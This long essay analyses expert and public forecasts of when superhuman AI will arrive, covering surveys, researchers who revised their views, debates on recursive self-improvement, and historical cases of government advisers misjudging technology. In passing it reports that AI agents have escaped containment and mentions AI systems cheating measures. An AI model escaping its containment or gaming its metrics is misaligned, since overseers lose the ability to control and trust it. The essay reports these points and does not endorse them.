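In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that is closer to the question of feasibility. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured in "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

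The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap had closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. But the two groups still disagreed widely about extreme consequences, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, even when they assumed the speed-up had happened.

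These numbers come from only 18 participants, so they are uncertain. They do suggest that a result can lead people to agree on how fast AI will advance, even though argument hasn't led them to agree on its dangers. But the participants were predicting their own reactions, and people don't always change their minds when they see a result they once called decisive.

### Four people who changed their minds

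In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Language models impressed him because they knew far more than any one person, even though they had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He concluded that they might learn in a better way than the brain does. Identical copies of a model can also share what each has learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking.

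Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. ChatGPT and its successors had mastered language much sooner than he expected. Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years, but he didn't find them urgent until he saw what the new systems could do.

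The third is Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers but isn't one. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and he had argued for some time that AI's inability to learn on the job was holding it back. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

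Patel changed his mind mainly because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. He thinks AI will improve at AI research in the same way, and he cites evidence that it is already speeding up that research.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, many computer scientists dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world in their lifetimes. They said there would be warning signs first, such as AI agents escaping from containment or AI solving the Millennium problems, and that those would be the time to panic. Both have now happened, and Aaronson has little patience with people who respond by choosing a new test.

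He is right about anyone who had called the old test decisive. The mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the Millennium problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, and anyone who believed that needs to revise their view. But some tests were bad. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be just another benchmark. Three years later, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel told him he had been right. A forecaster can tell the two cases apart by checking what a person said about the test before AI passed it.

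### The same results, longer timelines

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same advances as Patel, but his median date for full automation was still 2040 when Patel brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Erdil attributes most of the difference to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI improves itself on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and the loop runs long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

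Both think even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Although Erdil's median is 2040, he expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

Ramez Naam also doubts the loop. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that AI's self-improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each unit of progress leads to *r* further units, which lead to more in the same way. If *r* is below 1, each original unit produces a total of 1/(1 − *r*) units, including itself. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A loop five to ten times too weak has an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it would add only 11% to 25% to the original progress. Naam wrote this in September, two months before METR estimated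 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. He called for better data and admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slower change for a different reason. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) accepts that models are improving rapidly and says AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. But he argues that a new technology has to pass through four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and finally the reorganisation of work around it. He expects the last stage to take decades.

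His example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and left everything else alone, which didn't work well. The real gains came after about 40 years, when owners had learned to send power wherever they needed it and had rearranged their factories around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

Narayanan makes an exception for a sharp break with the past, such as AI that improves itself without people, but he doubts that the evidence points to one. That evidence includes Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel, by contrast, takes these figures as a sign that AI research is close to being automated.

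In a note on the same report, Narayanan compares AI research with software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, which would leave people the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next. Researchers who all use similar models may also arrive at similar ideas, so the field could discover less even if each researcher produces more.

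Much of this concerns how soon AI will change the economy, a separate question from whether anyone can build superhuman AI. A forecaster who counts Narayanan and Kapoor among the experts who expect superhuman AI to arrive late is partly counting their views on economic change.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Few people in this dispute think that if AI can settle the Riemann hypothesis, it can also do an accountant's job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model able to solve Millennium problems can't edit his videos.

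He argues that AI does best at problems that are clearly stated and easy to check, where it can try many ideas and combine methods from distant fields. Much of AI research is like that, because a company can run an experiment and see whether a new recipe makes a better model. He therefore expects AI to become excellent at AI research while it is still mediocre at most other jobs, and then to design successors that can do those jobs too.

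The philosopher Toby Ord objects that current systems can prove theorems but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He adds that new theory is the main point of mathematics, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know what works. His reply seems strong for small improvements to existing methods, but it is weaker if superhuman AI needs an idea that nobody knows how to test yet.

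Cindy Wu, another critic, disputes the claim that AI research is easy to check. She thinks most of the work is turning a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also points out that breakthroughs in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

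The transformer is a good example, but everyone remembers it because it generalised, while methods that helped with only one benchmark are easy to forget.

Some correct ideas have also failed early checks. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his circular orbits fitted the observations less well than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model did. An AI trained to maximise predictive accuracy might have rejected his theory. In *Terence Tao*, Patel introduced an interview about this episode by noting that the check on a correct theory can take decades or even millennia. He wrote that in March 2026, eight months before he changed his mind, and his new view depends on AI research having few problems of this kind.

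Forecasters' written reasons show the same split. The LEAP experts who were optimistic about the Millennium problems in 2025 often said that mathematics was easy to check. They were right about mathematics, but that doesn't justify expecting similar success where checking is hard. In the METR pilot, one participant thought that developers would train for a fixed set of research tasks and so score well "without achieving broad transfer of skills". Another doubted that those tasks captured novelty and open-ended planning.

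Mathematicians make a similar distinction within their own subject. Terence Tao praised the progress behind the Riemann proof but said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. Kovac (2026) reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any practical uses of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they come at all.

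Both camps now expect AI to prove more theorems, so further proofs are unlikely to make them agree. AI beating more video games won't make them agree either if Erdil already expects that in 2027. A better test would be whether AI-led research soon produces models that learn unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as people do. Patel's argument implies that it will, while Narayanan's gives no reason to expect it.

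### Changes in the other direction

Hinton, Bengio, Patel and Aaronson all moved towards earlier dates for superhuman AI or became more alarmed about it, but four converts are weak evidence of how the field's views are changing. Suppose 1,000 well-known people follow AI closely, and in one year 5% of them move to much earlier dates and 5% to much later ones. A journalist could then find fifty converts to either view, even if the average forecast hadn't changed. Dramatic conversions also attract more attention than someone adding five years to a forecast.

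Forecasts have moved later as well. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in December 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. In June 2026 Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance in *My AI Opinions* that by 2034 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's newer timelines over the shorter ones in *AI 2027*. He also left some probability for dates after 2045, partly because the *AI as Normal Technology* team and other smart people seemed to think them possible. Since he was partly following other forecasters, his revision shouldn't count as separate evidence.

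Disappointment can change minds too. After OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of many people's hopes in August 2025, some of them moved towards the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned them that they might not have understood the thesis. The thesis depends on how slowly people and organisations adapt, so the performance of one model, weak or strong, is little evidence for or against it.

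LEAP is a better measure of how often experts change their minds than a list of those who did, because its panel includes people whose opinions stayed the same. Most participants' 2026 forecasts of AI's impact were within one level of their 2025 forecasts, and the rest split fairly evenly between higher and lower. They gave those answers before AI solved its first Millennium problem, so LEAP does not yet have data on how many experts, if any, changed their minds as Patel did.

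## Who counts as an expert and what they have at stake

A field's average forecast can change even if nobody in the field changes their mind. Suppose sixty researchers expect superhuman AI in 2060 and forty expect it in 2035, which gives an average of 2050. Twenty of those who said 2060 then retire, and twenty newcomers who expect 2035 replace them. If everyone else keeps the same forecast, the average moves to 2045 and the median moves from 2060 to 2035.

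People can also drop out of a survey without leaving the field. Suppose that, instead of anyone retiring, twenty of the researchers who expect 2035 take jobs at companies that don't let them publish. A survey of published authors now reaches only eighty people, and their average forecast is about 2054.

If a field has two camps whose opinions stay fixed, then

change in the average = change in one camp's share × difference between the camps' averages.

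If the two camps' forecasts are 25 years apart, shifting 20 percent of the sample from one camp to the other moves the average by five years. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence moved by about 13 years. By this rough estimate, a change in membership alone could explain that move only if about half the sample had switched camps, which seems unlikely. A change in membership could more easily explain the five-year change in the following round.

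### Waiting for a new generation

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It compared the small subfields where they had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

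After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise took about five years to make up for the fall. Most of the new authors were from other fields, not rivals of the star, and they drew on different literature. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1% rose even more, by about 38%.

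Outsiders apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. But fewer outsiders arrived where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

The study counts papers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether the newcomers were right. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as those where research is so expensive that a few large teams dominate, which is a fair description of work on the largest AI models. They add that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, was 75 when he announced that he had changed his mind about AI.

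Replacement by retirement would also be slow. If 4% of researchers leave each year and are replaced, half of the original members will remain after 17 years. Counting from 2026, that is 2043. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Growth can change a field much faster. If membership grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, newcomers outnumber the original members within four years.

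However, the newcomers to AI companies may not be young. Inc. Russia reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. More of these hires therefore already have established careers, and probably settled opinions about AI.

### The split between companies and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers about AI that improves AI. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, and nine were at universities. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

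Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself by designing better successors that would then do the same. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. They disagreed about how long this would take and whether it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers mostly thought a series of ordinary improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

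Both sides had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. The divide may also be partly between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there, and several described similar attitudes in Germany and Britain.

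Selection may partly explain why the participants agreed that recursive improvement is possible. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and someone who thinks the subject is silly would probably have declined. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through professional contacts and recommendations.

LEAP's first results don't show the same divide. Its researchers compared pairs of expert groups, such as economists and industry specialists, 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, where chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at one of five leading AI companies. If those 20 gave dates ten years earlier than the rest of the industry group, they would move the group's average by less than three years, so LEAP could easily have missed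 a real gap.

The gap between LEAP's experts and the heads of AI companies is much clearer. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. In 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 as the date for a similar milestone, assuming it arrives this century.

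Company leaders have been wrong too. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. But there are only a handful of leaders, and their job includes raising money, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what their researchers think.

### Why surveys miss company staff

AI Impacts invites only published authors, so it never hears from a company researcher whose employer keeps their work secret.

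Suppose that company staff make up 20% of all AI researchers, and that half of researchers publish in a given year, whether or not they work at a company. Company staff then also make up 20% of authors. If companies become more secretive and only 10% of their staff publish, the staff's share of authors falls to about 5%. If company staff expect superhuman AI 25 years earlier than everyone else, the average forecast in a survey of authors will be nearly four years later than the true average for the field.

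A survey team could give more weight to the company researchers who still publish, but this would work only if they resembled their colleagues who don't. They may not, because companies have the most reason to withhold the work closest to their best models. The problem could also get worse. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release.

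### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic has published the largest survey of opinion inside an AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares August 2026 answers from 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults. The table also includes a result on scientific studies from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

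| Expectation or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| Average share of own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| A task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

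The two groups mostly agree about what AI can do now. According to TecnoAndroid, about a quarter of each group thinks a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would.

The survey compares company staff with the public, so it doesn't directly measure the gap with academic AI researchers. Its closest comparison group is Americans who work in computing, engineering or science and use AI regularly. They expect AI to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, which is 12 points above the average for all workers but 35 points below Anthropic's staff. Technical work and familiarity with AI therefore seem to account for about a quarter of the gap between all workers and Anthropic's staff.

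Many of Anthropic's employees didn't answer. Inc. Russia puts the company's workforce at more than 3,500 in October, and The Week's *Anthropic* gives 5,300 in November, so between a quarter and two fifths of the staff probably took part. Employees with little interest in AI's future may have been less likely to reply, but 91% of those who did reply gave the same answer, so the majority among all employees is probably still large.

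### Four explanations for the gap

Staff at AI companies may expect more from AI because they have seen more of what it can do. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that Anthropic's staff often try unreleased models and have bigger budgets for using AI. It also quotes the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, who thinks Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do today. The objection has some force, but staff may have learned more about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do now. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what AI was like two and four years ago, and remember the arguments against further progress that turned out to be false. Someone with that experience could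 agree with the public about today's AI and still expect much more by 2030.

If private knowledge is the main cause, company staff should make better forecasts about models that are still secret, and outsiders should move towards the staff's view once they see those models. A little evidence supports the second effect. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the share of Americans expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in September, the month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The samples were large enough that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it closed only a tenth of the gap between the public and insiders. The forecasts about scientific studies will be a better test because they can be checked by the end of 2027.

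**Self-selection.** People who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to work at an AI company. Some company researchers in the interviews said that "deep believers" often leave universities for AI companies, and the headline of *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's staff as "true believers".

For self-selection alone to turn the public's 39% into 91%, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to work at Anthropic as people who don't:

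(0.91/0.09) / (0.39/0.61) ≈ 16.

That factor is large but not absurd, since few people who think AI is overrated would apply. Surveying recruits on their first day and again a year later would help settle the matter. If they arrive with the same expectations as their colleagues, self-selection is the better explanation. If they arrive with ordinary expectations that later shift, something inside the company changed them, although it could be social pressure as easily as evidence.

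**Commercial interest.** Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and nearly all its employees are now millionaires, according to The Week. The value of their shares depends on what investors think AI will be able to do. iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu* reports that the company's prospectus said AI could change the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did.

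Employees who fill in an internal poll gain little by exaggerating, but money can also affect what people sincerely believe. If it does, staff without shares should give later dates for superhuman AI than colleagues who own a lot of them, and people should give later dates after they sell. If companies are deliberately exaggerating, their public claims should be bolder than their staff's private forecasts. The four former company researchers in the interviews had mixed views, which fits this explanation. But sceptics may be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to tell.

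Academics have their own incentives to doubt or avoid talk of an intelligence explosion. One PhD student said that those who talk about it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding, and a professor said that people who don't criticise come across as not knowing enough. Academics also have a good reason for caution, because AI researchers have for decades made promises they couldn't keep.

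If reputation is holding academics back, we would expect them to give earlier dates in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and professors with secure jobs to be more willing to give early dates than academics looking for jobs. Some academics may not have thought much about the question, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever consider it. If they haven't, their late dates would be closer to a default answer than a considered rejection of the company view.

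All four explanations could be partly true. Private knowledge gives an outsider a reason to think that company staff are right, but self-selection and commercial interest do not. Academic reluctance is a reason to trust the academics' late dates less, but it doesn't make the companies' early dates more accurate.

### Warnings that could hurt an employer

Some company researchers say things that could cost them or their colleagues money. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned while the company was preparing to go public. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by building systems that could improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more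 than 10%.

Coxon's post drew nearly 150 million views. A wish to raise the share price doesn't explain these warnings well, since they could have frightened investors or led to strict regulation. But investors could also read a warning that AI could kill everyone as a sign that it will be extremely powerful, and the share sale broke records. The warnings are good evidence that some insiders sincerely expect very powerful AI, but weaker evidence that they are right, because a sincere believer could have joined the company for the same mistaken reasons as everyone else there.

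Business interests can also favour doubt. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, told Olson that the intelligence explosion isn't as real as Anthropic thinks, and that bottlenecks will take years to solve. Replit uses Anthropic's models to help its customers write software. It might have less to sell if those models became good enough for customers not to need Replit's help.

A statement is usually more informative when it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose a company researcher would publicly say "superhuman AI is near" with 90% probability if the internal evidence for it is strong and 60% probability if the evidence is weak, and would otherwise say "it's far off". Hearing "it's near" has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in favour of strong evidence. Hearing "it's far off" has a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, in favour of weak evidence. For an academic with the opposite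 incentives, "it's near" would be the more informative answer. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot from the few people who disagree with their own institution, as long as no private grudge or rival business explains the disagreement.

### When new members improve a field's judgement

A field becomes more accurate when people join or leave it for reasons connected with being right. The outsiders in the life sciences study are a promising example, because they brought knowledge from other fields and other scientists found their work useful. Physicists or neuroscientists who moved into AI could do the same if they tested its assumptions with methods that AI researchers don't normally use. A field would also improve if people who forecast poorly lost influence, but hardly any AI researchers keep records of their forecasts.

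When people choose an employer because it shares their opinions, colleagues can come to agree more without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a company and a university each have 50 researchers, half of whom expect superhuman AI soon. Researchers then change jobs until 45 of the 50 at the company expect it soon and only 5 of the 50 at the university do. The chance that two colleagues agree has risen from about 50% to about 82%. Someone who observed only one of the two workplaces would see opinions converging, but the 100 researchers as a whole are still evenly split.

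If a company hires only people who expect superhuman AI soon, nearly all of its staff will expect it soon whether or not they are right, so their agreement is almost no evidence about when it will arrive.

Experts' choices about where to work are more informative when evidence causes them. A sceptic who joins an AI company after an impressive experiment has learned something, and so has a believer who leaves after a disappointing one. But if fifty people move because of the same experiment, their moves still reflect only that one experiment.

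The most informative opinions would come from researchers who were undecided when they joined an AI lab, have since seen its unpublished results, and have little financial stake in the answer. If most of them came to expect superhuman AI soon, outsiders would have a good reason to expect it too. If they remained as divided as the rest of the field, self-selection and financial interest would seem to explain their colleagues' confidence better than the unpublished results do.

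## What government technology advisers have said

Ministers seldom read AI papers. Their advisers ask researchers what they think, summarize the answers in a few pages, and send the summary to people who set budgets or write laws. Even if researchers are right about superhuman AI, advisers can lose or delay their view at any of these steps.

Advisers can only report what they hear, and the company researchers who know the most are often unable to talk. Even an accurate summary of what advisers hear can mislead. Suppose two thirds of the researchers an adviser consults expect superhuman AI after 2050, and the rest expect it by 2035. The adviser can accurately write that most experts think it is decades away, but a minister who reads only that may plan as if it had no chance of arriving early.

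Officials also tend to want advice on immediate decisions, such as whether to fund a laboratory, and researchers know this. In 1972 ten AI researchers met at Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. They predicted several risks but put off acting on them. Powell (2023) argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate, and that they delayed partly because their funding was under threat.

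### Lord Cherwell and the V-2

In 1943 the British government had to decide whether Germany was building a long-range rocket. Agents and prisoners said it was, and aircraft had photographed large objects at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast. Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, the physicist Lord Cherwell, suspected a hoax.

British experts mostly assumed that such a rocket would burn cordite, the solid propellant used in ammunition. They knew cordite well. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1945), a speaker mentioned Britain's own work on cordite rockets. The trouble with cordite follows from the basic equation of rocketry, which ignores gravity and air resistance:

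speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch / weight after the fuel is gone).

A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel in the container that stores it, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure. If the casing is so heavy that fuel is only a third of the total weight, the ratio of full to empty weight is 1.5, and the rocket gains about 0.4 times its exhaust speed. The real V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons and burned about nine tons of alcohol and liquid oxygen, so its ratio was about 3.25 and it gained about 1.2 times its exhaust speed. With equal exhaust speeds, the cordite rocket would reach a third of the V-2's speed and fly roughly an eighth as far.

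Anyone who assumed cordite therefore had to imagine something enormous. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, records how the estimates changed. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, presented the second and third estimates.

| Source of estimate | Length | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Office paper, 11 April 1943 | 95 feet | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
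| Sandys, 14 May 1943 | 20 feet | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| Sandys, 28 June 1943 | about 38 feet | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| The actual V-2 | 46 feet | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

The first guess about the weight and warhead was the most accurate. Further work made the estimates worse because the experts assumed the wrong fuel when they interpreted new evidence.

At a Defence Committee meeting on 29 June, Cherwell argued that the giant rocket was unlikely to exist. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, he reasoned that the enormous thrust needed for take-off would require an enormous charge of solid fuel, and therefore a very large rocket and a conspicuous launcher. He found it hard to believe that Germany would put its effort into such an unwieldy weapon. The objects at Peenemünde were also lying in the open without camouflage, so he thought they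 might be decoys to draw attention away from a real weapon, perhaps a flying bomb.

Sandys replied that a hoax would be absurd if its most likely result was a heavy air raid on a valuable research station. R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, agreed. Three days earlier, an intelligence report had concluded that the evidence was "beyond doubt of 'planting'" (reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, *Miracle Weapons*, 1943).

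Cherwell was right that a 60-ton rocket made little sense and that Germany was developing a flying bomb. But he mistakenly treated the problems of a cordite rocket as evidence against any rocket. The American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a rocket on petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926 and published a paper on liquid propellants ten years later. One German prisoner had told the British that the fuel was alcohol. An AI adviser would make the same mistake by concluding that nobody can build superhuman AI because current methods can't produce it.

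The committee didn't wait for Cherwell to change his mind, and 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde on 17 August. Nine days later, Sandys wrote in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943) that a new high-energy fuel would make a range of 200 miles "by no means impossible". British intelligence didn't work out the true weight until the summer of 1944, partly from the wreckage of a test rocket that had crashed in Sweden. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September.

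### Vannevar Bush and the intercontinental missile

Vannevar Bush directed American wartime research, including the early Manhattan Project. *Science: The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) was his report to the president on postwar science. That December he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket able to deliver an atomic bomb accurately to a city would be impossible for many years. He said that nobody in the world knew how to build one and that Americans could leave it out of their thinking.

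Simple arithmetic supported him. The V-2 had a range of about 200 miles and had reached roughly 3,300 miles an hour in testing. To fly 3,000 miles, a rocket needs to reach about 13,000 miles an hour, which is about four times the V-2's speed and takes about sixteen times the energy per pound. V-2s also often missed by several miles. If the error grew in proportion to distance, a rocket that missed by 5 miles at a range of 200 would miss by 75 at 3,000, too far for a 1945 atomic bomb to damage its target.

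Another adviser, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, was less doubtful. In *Where We Stand*, which Gorn and von Kármán reprint, he gave the US air force a drawing of a 6,000-mile rocket. Bush remained doubtful and argued in 1949 that such missiles would cost far too much.

Bush was right that nobody knew how to build the missile in 1945, but he judged it by the bombs available then. A hydrogen bomb could destroy a city from two or three miles away, so in February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the air force to relax its accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to that distance. Guidance therefore had to improve much less than Bush had supposed. The air force gave the missile high priority the next month, and the Soviet Union flew the first one in August 1957, less than twelve years after Bush's testimony.

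Twelve years is arguably "many years", so the forecast wasn't terrible. The advice to stop thinking about the missile was much worse, because work on a weapon that takes years to develop has to start well before anyone knows how to finish it.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting more than fifty people, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from several researchers.

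Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments mainly on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as its problem gets bigger. If a chess player has 30 legal moves each turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and about 656 billion of eight. Programs could handle this growth only when people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

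Several respected scientists had written to Lighthill with predictions such as machine intelligence beyond the human level by 2000. He agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes them as roughly evenly split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years to human-level intelligence, so about two thirds agreed with Lighthill that it wouldn't come by 2000. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* adds that these researchers weren't especially optimistic, despite early AI's reputation for optimism.

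So Lighthill matched the majority on timing, and the majority was right about the twentieth century. His advice on funding was much more distinctive. He supported practical automation and computer models of the brain but saw little case for the work between them, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem-solving. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that this work was basic research with the clear aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, remarked that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers.

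McCarthy himself thought that human-level AI needed fundamental discoveries nobody had yet made, so he and Lighthill disagreed less about timing than about what to fund. Lighthill's view prevailed. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next big national effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982. A long wait was a weak reason to cut basic research, since basic research is supposed to produce the missing discoveries.

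### "At least decades" in 2016

The White House consulted far more widely in 2016. Officials held five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended, and received 161 written responses. The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), said there was a "current consensus" among private-sector experts that general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. The council's technology committee agreed. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called human-level AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

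A footnote to the word "decades" gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now, which shows little consensus. Fifteen pages later, the council cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points gives about 41% by 2036, the end of the 20 years in the cover letter.

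That survey used a definition that was easier to meet, and its respondents included people with a special interest in general AI. The AI Impacts survey of the same year used a harder one, and a straight line through its averaged forecast gives about 22% by 2036. Few people would call either figure "very unlikely". The advisers based their general view on what researchers said but expressed it with much more confidence.

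They may have been wary of hype, since the footnote also mentions Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be the best chess player within 10 years, when it actually took 40. They also had little need for a precise date, because they thought the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected them of playing AI down to avoid alarming the public. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), however, called the result "very promising" because the council had recommended research on longer-term risks.

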